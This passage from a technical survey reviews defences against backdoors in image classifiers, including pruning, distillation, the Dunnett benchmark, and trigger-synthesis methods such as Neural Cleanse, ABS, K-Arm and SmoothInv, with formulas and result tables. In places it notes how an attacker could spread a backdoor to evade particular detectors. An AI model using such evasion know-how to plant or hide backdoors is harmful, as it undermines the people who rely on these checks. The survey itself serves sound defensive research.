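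In the one-shot setting, Chai and Chen used one image per class, ten in all on CIFAR-10, and varied them with random crops and reflections. Over five attacks, AWM left an average attack success rate of 9.8% and an average accuracy of 75.1%, compared with 36.2% and 61.9% for ANP. Chai and Chen treat an attack success rate of about 10% as complete removal, apparently because they count images that really belong to the target class. They also call the loss of accuracy minimal, which understates a drop of about 13 percentage points from the average of 88.2% before the repair.

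More surprisingly, much of AWM's success against the backdoor with ten images came from masking weights instead of pruning neurons, a gentler form of pruning. Against the BadNets attack, this change cut ASR from 34.38% to 10.16% without any input pattern. Adding the pattern mainly helped accuracy, which rose from 73.34% to 80.38%. The gains were divided in roughly the same way for the other attacks tested.

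Channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP), from 2022, uses no images at all. For each filter, it computes the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which bounds how much the filter can magnify a change in its input. A filter that reacts strongly to a small trigger should have a high value. CLP prunes filter $i$ of layer $l$ if its value $u_{l,i}$ exceeds

$$\bar{u}_l+\lambda s_l,$$

where $\bar{u}_l$ and $s_l$ are the mean and standard deviation for the layer. With $\lambda=3$, the usual setting, at most a tenth of the filters in a layer can lie above the threshold, whatever the distribution. If the attacker's training spreads the backdoor over more filters than that, CLP can't remove all of them.

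In Pang and colleagues' unlabelled distillation, a student learns from a teacher as in NAD, but the teacher is the suspect model itself and the student starts as a partly randomised copy of it. Pang and colleagues replace 1% of the weights in the first layers with random numbers, rising to 27% in the deepest blocks, then train the student to match the teacher's outputs on clean images. The random weights break the link between trigger and target class, and nothing in the clean images trains the student to restore it. Randomising mostly the early layers instead lowered accuracy by about five points.

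They compared this method, using 2,500 unlabelled images, with others that had the same number of labelled ones. The averages below cover six attacks.

| Method | CIFAR-10: average ASR | Worst attack | ACC | Traffic signs: average ASR | Worst attack | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 97.18% | Blended, 100% | 92.74% | 97.48% | BadNets and Blended, 100% | 97.91% |
| Fine-tuning | 21.31% | LC, 97.14% | 91.98% | 54.87% | BadNets, 99.99% | 99.81% |
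| Fine-Pruning | 22.55% | LC, 60.23% | 92.25% | 51.82% | SIG, 99.06% | 99.72% |
| NAD | 11.26% | LC, 52.74% | 91.82% | 31.83% | SIG, 96.64% | 99.83% |
| ANP | 1.56% | LC, 4.62% | 90.14% | 16.29% | SIG, 78.43% | 95.84% |
| Unlabelled distillation | 3.74% | WaNet, 9.86% | 91.59% | 0.54% | SIG, 1.59% | 97.05% |

The unlabelled method was the only one whose worst result was below 10% on both datasets. It had a large clean set, though, with about 60 images per class even on the traffic signs.

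*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2024) presents ULRL, which starts like RNP, by raising the loss on clean images. It then flags neurons whose weights changed unusually much, in the final layer only, which has one neuron per class. Next, it restores the original model, gives the flagged neurons new random weights, and fine-tunes the whole network with a penalty if those neurons turn back towards their old weights. In a worked example with the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, ULRL flagged two of the ten neurons, including the one for the target class.

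With 1% of the training data, ULRL reduced the average ASR over 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98.18% to 1.23%. On CIFAR-100, where 1% is only five images per class, the average ASR over eight attacks was 0.00% after ULRL. Average ACC rose slightly on both datasets, mostly because of one attack, Blind, which had left the models with low ACC. On CIFAR-100, ACC rose by 24.6 points for Blind and fell by about one point on average for the other seven attacks.

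These results are less useful to a defender than they look. Min and colleagues didn't measure recovery accuracy (RA), so the repaired model may assign some triggered images to another wrong class instead of the target class. They also set the penalty strength separately for each dataset and architecture, at values from 0.001 to 1. A defender with an unknown model could test how each setting affects clean accuracy, but not whether it removes the backdoor.

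### Results that disagree

A method's developers usually run the tests that show it beating its predecessors. Li et al. and Min et al. both tested three of the methods above against Blended on CIFAR-10, each using 500 clean images and a version of ResNet-18.

| Method | ASR in Li and colleagues | Change in ACC | ASR in Min and colleagues | Change in ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 68.22% | −7.9 points | 9.95% | −1.8 points |
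| ANP | 0.50% | −0.8 points | 5.28% | −6.5 points |
| RNP | 0.33% | −0.5 points | 0.00% | −23.1 points |

Fine-Pruning looks useless in the first pair of results but quite good in the second, while RNP goes from almost perfect to ruining the classifier. Li and colleagues tuned Fine-Pruning, NAD and ANP for the best performance on each attack, while Min and colleagues mostly used the standard versions in BackdoorBench. Tuning may explain the difference in ANP's results, but it can't explain why Fine-Pruning did so much worse when tuned. Differences in how the two groups set up the attack may also have contributed.

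### The benchmark of 16 methods

Dunnett and colleagues' survey includes the broadest comparison of these methods, with 122,236 experiments. They tested 15 of the 18 removal methods they had surveyed, plus plain fine-tuning. They created 288 attack scenarios by planting eight backdoors (BadNets, Blended, SIG, LF, SSBA, IAB, BPP and WaNet) in four network architectures, using CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, and poisoning 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data.

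In each scenario, the defender had 2, 10 or 100 clean samples per class (SPC), and the repair was repeated with ten random draws of clean images. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, even 2 SPC means 400 images. All methods used default settings from BackdoorBench or the original papers. This may put some methods at a disadvantage, but a real defender can't tune a method against an unknown trigger either.

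Because clean accuracy differs so much between datasets, Dunnett and colleagues expressed the losses as shares of the accuracy before repair:

$$\text{ARR}=\frac{\text{ACC}_{\text{pre}}-\text{ACC}_{\text{post}}}{\text{ACC}_{\text{pre}}}, \qquad \text{RDR}=\frac{\text{ACC}_{\text{pre}}-\text{RA}_{\text{post}}}{\text{ACC}_{\text{pre}}}.$$

If a model's ACC falls from 90% to 81%, and it then assigns 54% of triggered images to their true class, its accuracy reduction ratio (ARR) is 0.1 and its recovery difference ratio (RDR) is 0.4. Both are ideally zero.

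The main finding was that most newer methods did not substantially improve on plain fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning, which both date from 2018. No pruning method had better median results than Fine-Pruning, though ANP, BNP, CLP and NPD (which adds a small filtering layer to the network) came close. AWM and RNP were both designed to improve on ANP but consistently did worse. They preserved clean accuracy well but had high median ASR, so they often left the backdoor in place. These results seem to conflict with those in the papers that introduced AWM and RNP, perhaps because those papers covered fewer settings.

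Among the fine-tuning methods, only FT-SAM and SAU clearly removed backdoors better than plain fine-tuning, but both lost more clean accuracy. SAU, also from 2023, trains the model on altered images that both the original and the partly repaired model misclassify in the same way. The RDR of both methods still varied widely, so even these methods often failed to restore the right answer for triggered images. NAD did about as well as plain fine-tuning.

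Reducing the clean data generally affected the fine-tuning methods more than the pruning methods. With 2 clean images per class instead of 100, FT-SAM and NAD lost much more clean accuracy and restored fewer triggered images. SAU declined in the same way, but less. BNP changed little, and ANP kept its clean accuracy, though its median ASR rose. The ANP results may be consistent with Chai and Chen's finding that ANP breaks down with ten images, because most of the benchmark uses more than that. Even the smallest budget is 20 images on CIFAR-10 and 400 on Tiny-ImageNet.

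Other conditions mattered about as much. Results were generally worse on traffic signs than on CIFAR-10, and worse still on Tiny-ImageNet. CLP lost far more accuracy on EfficientNet than on other architectures, and ANP left more backdoors in MobileNet. Even against BadNets, the oldest and simplest attack, most methods' results varied widely. The share of poisoned training data made little difference except to FT-SAM, which did worse when less of the data was poisoned. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that these methods depend on signs of a backdoor, such as the high singular values used by CLP, that are probably specific to the settings where the methods' developers first saw them.

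Dunnett and colleagues did not include ULRL among the 16 methods they tested. They also left out unlabelled distillation, because a fair test would have needed several outside sets of images.

The benchmark gives little evidence that methods do better by synthesising a trigger first, even though this supplies evidence of the backdoor that clean images lack. Neural Cleanse, the best-known of these methods, reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and prunes the neurons that react to the suspicious one. It had clearly worse ASR and RDR than Fine-Pruning, although Dunnett and colleagues ran it only on CIFAR-10, the easiest of the three datasets, because the computation it needs grows with the number of classes. They excluded two other synthesis methods, MESA and BAERASER, which require the defender to know the target class and the trigger's approximate size and position. The benchmark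 therefore includes only one method that reconstructs a trigger and then repairs the model, and most of the eight attacks use triggers unlike the small fixed patch that Neural Cleanse was built to find.

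## Recovering a small fixed trigger from the model

Clean images contain no pattern that sets off the backdoor, so trigger synthesis tries to produce one. The earliest methods, from 2019, assume that the trigger is small and that it looks the same and sits in the same place in every image, like the yellow square on the road signs.

### A backdoor as a shortcut

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang et al., 2019) describes a backdoor as a shortcut into the target class. A small sticker is unlikely to make a clean road-sign model classify every sign as a warning sign. The sticker would have to outweigh the word STOP on one sign and the number on another, so it would probably have to cover much of the picture. A backdoored model is about as hard to push towards "warning" or "stop" as a clean one. But a small yellow square is enough to make it classify any sign as "speed limit", because the attacker trained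 it to react that way.

Let $\delta_i$ be the size of the smallest single change that moves images of all other classes into class $i$, and let $|T|$ be the size of the attacker's trigger for the target class $t$. Wang and colleagues expect that

$$\delta_t \le |T| \ll \min_{i\neq t}\delta_i.$$

The first inequality holds almost by definition, since the trigger is itself a change that moves images into the target class. The second is an assumption. Large triggers are easier to notice, so attackers have a reason to keep them small, but they don't have to. A small change may also be enough to move images into some clean classes.

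### The mask and the pattern

To search for a patch with gradients, the defender has to describe it with numbers that can change gradually. Neural Cleanse uses two arrays. The pattern $\Delta$ contains a colour for every pixel of the image, and the mask $m$ contains a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original:

$$\hat{x}_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}.$$

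Here $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's row and column, and $c$ is the colour channel. A mask value of 0 leaves the image unchanged, 1 shows only the pattern, and 0.3 mixes 30% of the pattern with 70% of the image. A real sticker's mask has only zeros and ones, but a gradient search has to pass through the values in between.

For a candidate class $y$, the defender then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \sum_{x\in D_m} \mathcal{L}\big(f(\hat{x},\theta),\,y\big) \;+\; \lambda \|m\|_1,$$

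where $D_m$ is the clean set, as before. The first term is the cross-entropy loss that the attacker used to plant the backdoor, but here, as in model inversion, the parameters stay fixed.

The second term, the L1 norm, is the sum of the mask values. If every value is 0 or 1, the norm is the number of pixels the patch covers, so a 4 × 4 square has a norm of 16. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between a small patch and an effective one. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch still sends more than 99% of the clean images to class $y$. As a result, the masks for different classes have similar success rates and differ mainly in size.

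The defender doesn't know which class is the target, so the search has to run once for each class. For a model with ten classes, this gives ten masks and ten patterns.

For a traffic-sign model with a 4 × 4 white square as its trigger, the search found a patch in the same corner with a norm of 14.71. For a face model whose trigger was a 24 × 24 square with a norm of 576, the recovered patch had a norm of only 171. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the difference: the penalty removes pixels that the backdoor doesn't need, and the model may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour. The recovered patches still had attack success rates (ASR) above 97.5%.

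### Testing for an unusually small mask

The search returns a mask for every class even when the model is clean, so the defender has to judge whether the smallest one is suspiciously small. Suppose a ten-class model gives masks with these invented norms:

52, 48, 55, 60, 47, 51, 58, 49, 54, 9.

The last class is clearly an outlier, and Neural Cleanse measures how far it deviates using the median absolute deviation. The median of the ten norms is 51.5. Their distances from it are 0.5, 3.5, 3.5, 8.5, 4.5, 0.5, 6.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 42.5, and the median of those distances is 3.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 5.19, which would approximate the standard deviation if the norms were normally distributed.

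A class's anomaly index is the distance of its mask norm from the median, divided by the scaled median absolute deviation. For the last class, this is 42.5 / 5.19, or about 8.2, far above the threshold of 2. The class with a norm of 60 has the next highest index, 1.6. It wouldn't be flagged even if its index were above 2, because its mask is larger than the median and only unusually small masks suggest a backdoor.

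The mean and standard deviation would give a much weaker signal than medians, which a single extreme value barely changes. The norm of 9 lowers the mean to 48.3 and raises the standard deviation to 14.4, so the last class is only 2.7 standard deviations below the mean.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. Four recognised digits, traffic signs or faces and had BadNets backdoors, triggered by a white square covering roughly 1% of the image. The other two came from the Trojan Attack, in which the attacker designs a trigger to excite particular neurons and then retrains part of the model. Both recognised 2,622 people, and their triggers covered 7% of the image. The smallest mask had an anomaly index above 3 in all six models and below 2 in all their clean counterparts.

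The test also flagged 23 clean classes in a backdoored face model with 1,283 classes. If the norms of the clean classes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them, or 29, would fall below the threshold by chance. But the test flagged no classes in the clean version of this model, so chance may not be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues consider the false alarms harmless because repairing these clean classes along with the backdoored one lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

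The outlier test works only if most classes are clean. When the researchers gave several traffic-sign classes their own triggers, the test became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had one, because there were too many small masks for them to count as outliers. The search itself still worked, and every backdoored class had a smaller mask than any clean class.

In 2019, looping over the classes was slow. On one Nvidia Titan X graphics card, the 1,283-class face model took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, and a full scan of a Trojan Attack model could take 17 days. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a shortened search for every class, then completed it only for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and 100 random ones for comparison. This cut the face model's scan from 5.2 hours to 1.3 and hardly changed the anomaly index (3.92 instead of 3.91).

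### What the clean images do in the search

Trigger synthesis uses clean images to limit which patches count as triggers, since the same patch has to work on images as different as a stop sign in the snow and a warning sign at dusk. Labels matter much less here than in fine-tuning, where they teach the model the right answers. For a trigger that works on every class, the defender needs labels only to exclude images that already belong to the candidate class.

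The total number of images probably matters more here than the number per class, because all the images constrain the same patch. With 2 samples per class (SPC), each candidate is constrained by 18 images on CIFAR-10 and 84 on the 43-class traffic sign dataset.

With very few images, the search can succeed without finding anything like a trigger. It is usually easy to fool a classifier on one photograph with tiny changes calculated for that photograph. If the clean set contained only that image, the search would find such a change for almost any class. With ten images the task is harder, but the patch may still exploit a coincidence, such as most of the ten signs standing in front of dark trees.

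Fewer images also make the outlier test less reliable. A patch that works on 1,000 images also works on any ten of them, so the smallest patch for the ten can't be larger than the smallest patch for the 1,000. Removing images therefore tends to shrink the masks. The target class's mask is already small because its trigger is small, so the clean classes' masks can shrink much more. When they do, the target class stands out less.

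*Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) shows that a pattern fitted to a few images can work poorly on new ones. They used the Neural Cleanse search on a clean ImageNet model to find a pattern that would make it label loggerhead turtles as kangaroos. In their ImageNet experiments, they fitted patterns to 50 images and required success on 90% of them. The turtle pattern changed about 27,000 of the image's roughly 50,000 pixels but worked on only 28% of the turtle images in the validation set. A planted trigger should work much better on new images, because the attacker trained the model to recognise it on many different pictures. But the outlier test compares the target class with the clean classes, so poorly fitted masks for the clean classes can still make its result unreliable.

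Wang and colleagues normally used the full training set for the search, which few defenders have. In an appendix, they repeated detection with half of the test images. This left about 6,300 images for the traffic-sign model, down from 35,288, and 325 images for a face model with 65 people, or five per person. The anomaly index was still above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one.

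Neural Cleanse performs much worse with only ten images. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, ran it on CIFAR-10 models whose triggers covered 6% of the image. It detected about 67% of the backdoors with all 50,000 training images, but only 20% with one image per class. The large triggers made this a hard test. On one architecture, Neural Cleanse found every trigger that covered up to 4% of the image but only 40% of those that covered 6%. With smaller triggers, using fewer images might have reduced the detection rate less.

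Neither experiment covers sample sizes between ten and 325 images, which include both 2 and 10 SPC on CIFAR-10. A defender can at least check for overfitting by setting aside some clean images and testing the finished patch on them.

According to the review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), DeepInspect, which makes its own clean images, appears to be worse than Neural Cleanse at detecting backdoors.

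### Starting from single neurons

ABS (artificial brain stimulation) needs only one clean image per class. It is named after the practice of applying a current to part of a brain and observing the response. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that changes the model's answer, whereas ABS first searches for a neuron that changes the answer and then for a pattern that activates that neuron.

The defender runs the model on a clean image and records every neuron's output. The defender then varies one neuron's value, keeping the rest of its layer at the recorded values, and computes the class scores each time. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, the score for "car" is 0.1 when the neuron has its normal value of 20. Increasing that value to about 70 raises the score to 1.2 and changes the model's answer.

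In most of these networks, the graph of each class score against a neuron's value is made up of straight segments, so it can be calculated exactly. But the number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so ABS samples values of the neuron instead. It takes extra samples wherever three neighbouring points don't lie on a straight line, which makes it less likely to miss a narrow peak.

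Let $Z_i(x)$ be the score for class $i$ on image $x$, and $Z_i(x;\,n{=}v)$ the same score when the defender sets neuron $n$ to the value $v$. The most that the neuron can raise class $i$ on every image from another class is

$$\text{lift}(n,i)=\min_{x:\,y_x\neq i}\Big[\max_v Z_i(x;\,n{=}v)-Z_i(x)\Big].$$

Taking the minimum excludes neurons that raise the class only for some images. ABS then ranks the neurons by the gap between each neuron's largest lift and its second largest. In the road-sign model, a neuron that responds to printed characters might raise both "stop" and "speed limit", so its gap would be small. A neuron that detects the yellow square should raise only "speed limit", so its gap should be large.

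Some ordinary neurons also pass this test, such as those that respond to a feature found in only one class. For each candidate, ABS therefore searches for an input pattern that drives the neuron to the value at the peak. This should be possible for a neuron that carries a backdoor, because the attacker's trigger can activate it in any image. According to Liu and colleagues, the activity of an ordinary neuron is more closely tied to that of its neighbours, which makes the required value hard to reach. ABS reports a backdoor if it finds a pattern that sends all the clean images to the same class.

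ABS can work with so few images because it relies on the assumption that a backdoor neuron near its critical value should raise the target class score regardless of the other neurons' activations. An ordinary feature raises a class score only in combination with other features, so its effect varies from image to image. If the assumption holds, any starting image works as well as another, and additional images mainly help to rule out ordinary neurons.

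Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, covering seven architectures and six datasets. With one image per class, it detected over 90% of the backdoors in most settings, and all of them in many. They acknowledge that ABS assumes that the trigger works on images of any class and that a single neuron is enough to raise the target class's score. If the attacker's training spreads the backdoor over several neurons that only work together, stimulating them one at a time may not reveal it.

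Some of the same researchers later found cases where ABS failed. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, tested it on models from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition set up by the US research agency IARPA. ABS averaged only 69% accuracy at telling backdoored models from clean ones over four rounds. In one model, the neuron that carried the backdoor ranked 134th, but ABS built triggers only for the top ten.

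### Faster searches with K-Arm

Many later methods keep the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse, as *UNICORN* (2023) points out, but change how the search works. K-Arm, for example, spends less time on classes that are not involved in the attack.

Stopping the search early, as Wang and colleagues did, can discard the target class. In a TrojAI model with 14 classes, the target's mask was still larger than most of the others after ten steps. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the choice of class as a bandit problem. Their method, K-Arm, gives each class two short rounds of optimisation, then chooses one class at a time for another round. In 70% of rounds it chooses the class with the best score, which is higher if the mask is small or has been shrinking quickly. Otherwise it chooses a class at random, so a target class whose mask is large at first still has a chance of being optimised further.

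Saving time matters even more if the trigger works only on images of one class, such as stop signs. The defender then has to search every ordered pair of classes, which for 1,000 classes means 999,000 searches instead of 1,000.

K-Arm can also rule out some classes before it starts. Training on the attacker's mislabelled images tends to raise the target class's score even on clean images. Shen and colleagues keep a class only if its score is in the top quarter for at least 65% of the clean images. On ImageNet, this cut the candidates from 1,000 to 20.

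The table shows some of their results, obtained on one graphics card. The round 1 models had five classes. The ImageNet test used seven backdoored and seven clean models, and the triggers worked on every class.

| Method | TrojAI round 1: accuracy | Time per model | ImageNet: accuracy | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72% | 10 minutes | 71% | 61 hours |
| Neural Cleanse, stopped early | 71% | 8 minutes | 64% | 12 hours |
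| ABS | 67% | 9 minutes | 100% | 1.4 hours |
| K-Arm | 90% | 5 minutes | 88% | 5 hours |
| K-Arm, candidates reduced first | not given | not given | 100% | 4 minutes |

Neural Cleanse searched every class in full but was still less accurate than K-Arm. Shen and colleagues attribute this to its long searches of clean classes, which found small natural features that behave like triggers. For example, pasting a dog's nose on a picture of a cat may make a model classify the picture as a dog.

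K-Arm also searches in the opposite direction to tell such features from planted triggers. If the model represents dogs and cats similarly, a small patch should be able to change its prediction from dog to cat as well as from cat to dog. A planted trigger usually has no small counterpart in the other direction. In rounds 2 to 4, where the models had more classes, this check raised K-Arm's accuracy from about 78% to about 90%. Neural Cleanse needed more than eight hours per model in those rounds.

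K-Arm reports a backdoor if the smallest mask has a norm below a fixed limit, 300 for the TrojAI models and 350 for ImageNet, rather than using an outlier test. The researchers studied the effect of this limit on 40 models whose status they knew, which a defender with a single suspect model can't do. But K-Arm came first or second in all four rounds on the TrojAI competition's hidden test models, so its results don't depend only on models whose status the researchers knew.

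### Better-guided searches with TABOR and pixel-wise inversion

In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried to exclude false triggers during the search. They found that, for a traffic-sign model, the Neural Cleanse formula often produced masks that were scattered over the image, very large, or on top of the sign itself. Other masks covered the real trigger but also many pixels around it.

TABOR adds four penalties to the loss. The first two discourage large masks and scattered ones. The third requires the model to classify the image correctly after the defender blacks out the masked area, which the model shouldn't be able to do if the patch covers the sign. The fourth requires the patch to produce the target class with the rest of the image blacked out, so pixels that contribute nothing tend to drop out of the mask. In the outlier test, TABOR also replaces the mask norm with a score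 that combines the patch's size, its smoothness and its effect on the model.

To measure how well the recovered mask $M$ matched the real one $M_t$, they calculated

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\|M\odot M_t\|_1}{\|M\|_1},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\|M\odot M_t\|_1}{\|M_t\|_1}.$$

Precision is low if the recovered patch extends beyond the trigger, and recall is low if it misses part of the trigger. The F1 score combines them and is 1 for a perfect match. For an 8 × 8 white square in the bottom right corner of traffic signs, TABOR raised F1 from 0.578 to 0.966. TABOR had the higher F1 on 18 of the 20 backdoored traffic-sign models. On ImageNet, it recovered some squares well but often found only a small part of a logo.

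TABOR's developers report that Neural Cleanse often missed white squares between 6 × 6 and 14 × 14 pixels on traffic signs, although Wang and colleagues had used it to detect squares of up to 14 × 14 on the same dataset. Differences in the models, images or settings could explain the conflicting results. Shen and colleagues found a smaller advantage for TABOR. In TrojAI round 1, its accuracy was 80%, compared with 72% for Neural Cleanse, but it took almost twice as long. Its accuracy fell to 55–60% in the later rounds. TABOR's third penalty relies on the trigger being away from the main object, which was true in its developers' experiments because they placed every trigger in a corner.

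Pixel-wise inversion, which Tao and colleagues introduced in 2022, drops the mask. Neural Cleanse multiplies the mask by the pattern, so the best value of each depends on the other, and the search easily gets stuck. It tends to leave many mask values between 0 and 0.1. Each changes a pixel only slightly, but the patch stops working if the defender sets too many of them to zero.

Tao and colleagues instead optimise two numbers for each pixel value, $b_p$ for making it brighter and $b_n$ for making it darker:

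$$\hat{x}=\text{clip}\Big(x+\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh b_p+1\big)\cdot 255-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh b_n+1\big)\cdot 255\Big),$$

where clip keeps the result in the valid range from 0 to 255. The expression $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh b+1)$ is almost 0 for any strongly negative $b$ and almost 1 for any large positive $b$. A pixel can therefore settle at no change and stay there while the search adjusts other pixels. With a single tanh for both directions, no change would lie on the steepest part of the curve, where the search is unlikely to settle. A penalty on the total change keeps the pattern small.

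In the turtle example, this method altered 822 pixels instead of 27,000, and the pattern worked on 70% of the validation images instead of 28%. The search took four minutes instead of nine. Across all the ImageNet tests, its patterns were about 100 times smaller than those of Neural Cleanse, and its search was about twice as fast.

Tao and colleagues argue that smaller patterns help defenders find backdoors. But their patterns came from clean models, where a detector shouldn't find a small trigger at all. A better search may shrink the masks of the clean classes as well as the target's, and Shen and colleagues had already blamed small natural features for false alarms. Detection therefore improves only if the target's mask shrinks more than those of the clean classes.

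## Synthesising triggers that are not small fixed patches

Neural Cleanse and most of its successors assume that the trigger is one small, fixed patch, and they fit that patch to many clean images at once. This assumption fails for WaNet, which warps the image, and for Blended, which blends in a second full-size picture. Even when the real trigger is a small patch, the search may find a different patch that also works. Later methods drop some of these assumptions, but most add a new one.

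### Many working triggers instead of one

A model backdoored with one trigger learns to react to many. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, backdoored a CIFAR-10 model with a 3 × 3 patch and ran an ordinary trigger search several times from random starting points. The recovered patches differed widely and formed a continuous set in the space of possible patches. Many had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the attacker's patch.

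One likely reason is that the training data in a simple attack contain no examples that teach the model to ignore similar patterns. A search then stops at any patch that works. One planted trigger was a checkerboard, and the model also reacted to the same board with black and white swapped, and to patterns between the two. A defender who recovers only the swapped board has found a real weakness, but training the model to ignore that board may leave the original trigger working.

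Qiao and colleagues' method, MESA (max-entropy staircase approximator), trains a small network to generate the whole set. Image generators normally learn from examples, but nobody has a collection of working triggers, not even the attacker. MESA only needs a way to test candidates. Let $s(r)$ be the average probability of the target class when the defender pastes patch $r$ onto clean images. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a patch, and its training minimises

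$$\max\big(0,\;\beta-s(G(z))\big)\;-\;\alpha\,\hat{I}\big(G(z);z\big).$$

The first term falls to zero once a patch reaches the success level $\beta$, so training doesn't push the generator towards stronger patches. The second term favours variety. It uses another network's estimate, $\hat I$, of the mutual information between a patch and the random numbers used to generate it, which would be zero if the generator always made the same patch. When Qiao and colleagues set $\alpha$ too low, the generator produced only a few different patches, and when they set it too high, many of the patches didn't work. They trained separate generators for $\beta$ = 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, which are the steps of the staircase.

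The researchers tested MESA on all 51 distinct black-and-white 3 × 3 patches, counting rotations, reflections and colour inversions as the same patch. The generated patches had an average attack success rate (ASR) above 94.3% for the true target class and below 5.8% for every other class. Retraining the models to ignore these patches reduced the original trigger's ASR to below 9.1% in all 51 cases. When the models were retrained on a single recovered patch instead, it stayed above 51% in the worst run.

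MESA used 8,000 clean images (800 per class), far more than most defenders have. The defender also has to know the size of the patch, and the researchers gave MESA the attacker's rule of placing it at a random position. Not knowing the target class is less of an obstacle than Dunnett and colleagues' survey suggests, because the defender can run MESA on every class in turn. Larger triggers would be harder to synthesise, because a trigger that covers a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, compared with 27 for a 3 × 3 colour patch.

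### Starting from one clean image

With one clean image, an ordinary search tends to find a change that fools the model only on that image. SmoothInv, introduced in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (Sun and Kolter, 2023), avoids this by changing the model whose gradients the search follows.

In an ordinary classifier, many tiny pixel changes can each raise a class's score slightly, and following the gradient combines them into something that looks like noise. Earlier research had found that gradients look different in robust classifiers, whose answers don't change when the pixels change slightly. To raise the probability of "speed limit" in such a model, the search has to add something that the model associates with speed-limit signs, such as a digit or a red ring. A backdoored model also associates the yellow square with that class, and the square has a large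 effect for its size.

Backdoored classifiers aren't normally robust, so SmoothInv averages the model's outputs over $N$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\bar f(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\big(D(x+\delta_i),\theta\big),\qquad \delta_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The function $D$ either removes the noise with a pre-trained diffusion model or does nothing. A change that depends on exact pixel values stops working in most of the noisy copies and so contributes little to the average. The planted trigger keeps working if the noise isn't too strong. Starting from a clean image $x$, the defender then takes 400 gradient steps towards the solution of

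$$\min_{\|p\|_2\le\epsilon}\; -\log \bar f_t(x+p),$$

where $t$ is the candidate class and $\epsilon$ limits the total change $p$. The formula has no mask and no size penalty to balance against the loss.

Work in the TrojAI programme may help explain why gradients can lead to a trigger. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), a study called GRASP found that the outputs of backdoored models often change slowly around triggered images, which makes those images easier to find with a gradient search. The same stability would help a trigger survive SmoothInv's noise.

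Sun and Kolter compared the methods on four models, giving each method the target class and one clean image at a time. The figures are average success rates over ten starting images.

| Source of the trigger | Polygon, 1,126 pixels | Square, 900 pixels | Pattern of 9 pixels | Single pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker | 100.00% | 54.00% | 99.29% | 79.73% |
| Neural Cleanse | 12.20% | 16.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
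| Pixel-wise inversion | 10.80% | 24.00% | 30.75% | 43.17% |
| Gradients without smoothing | 36.00% | 54.00% | 84.08% | 84.89% |
| SmoothInv, noise and denoising | 72.00% | 83.20% | 92.05% | 93.90% |
| SmoothInv, noise only | 88.00% | 88.20% | 99.50% | 99.53% |

Denoising made the results worse, probably because it weakens the trigger along with the noise. Sun and Kolter built a backdoor to exploit this, with a 10 × 10 patch of random noise as its trigger. Denoising made this trigger useless even at the lowest noise level, so the search could not find it. With noise but no denoising, SmoothInv recovered patterns that worked 64.84% of the time, or 91.24% with a larger $\epsilon$.

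The position of SmoothInv's patterns is better evidence that it found the attacker's trigger than their success rates are. For both of the smallest triggers, the patterns appeared in the top left corner, where the real triggers were. For the nine-pixel trigger, this happened even when the search started from a plain white or black picture. A high success rate alone doesn't show that SmoothInv found the trigger, because for the single-pixel backdoor, even unsmoothed gradients produced a pattern that worked more often than the attacker's pixel.

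SmoothInv also needs slightly more data than one image. For each starting image, Sun and Kolter tried eight combinations of noise level and $\epsilon$ and kept the pattern that worked most often on other images. The defender also needs other images to identify the target class. Neural Cleanse identifies it by the size of the change, but SmoothInv uses the same $\epsilon$ for every class. The defender therefore adds each class's pattern to other clean images and checks whether it still works. In Sun and Kolter's tests, only the true target's pattern did.

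The method still assumes a patch. Sun and Kolter report that it doesn't work for warping, photo filters or faint changes that differ from image to image, and they suspect the limit on $p$ is the reason. A slight warp moves every edge in the picture, so the total change in pixel values can be large even when a person sees no difference.

### Constraining features instead of pixels

A warp changes different pixels in each image, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce it. A defender could instead train a neural network $T$ to transform whole images until the suspect model assigns them to the candidate class. But a network that can learn to warp any image can also learn to add a different misleading detail to each one, which would work on a clean model too. The search therefore needs a restriction that a planted trigger satisfies and most other changes don't. Three methods base this restriction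 on the features, the values that the suspect model computes in a late layer.

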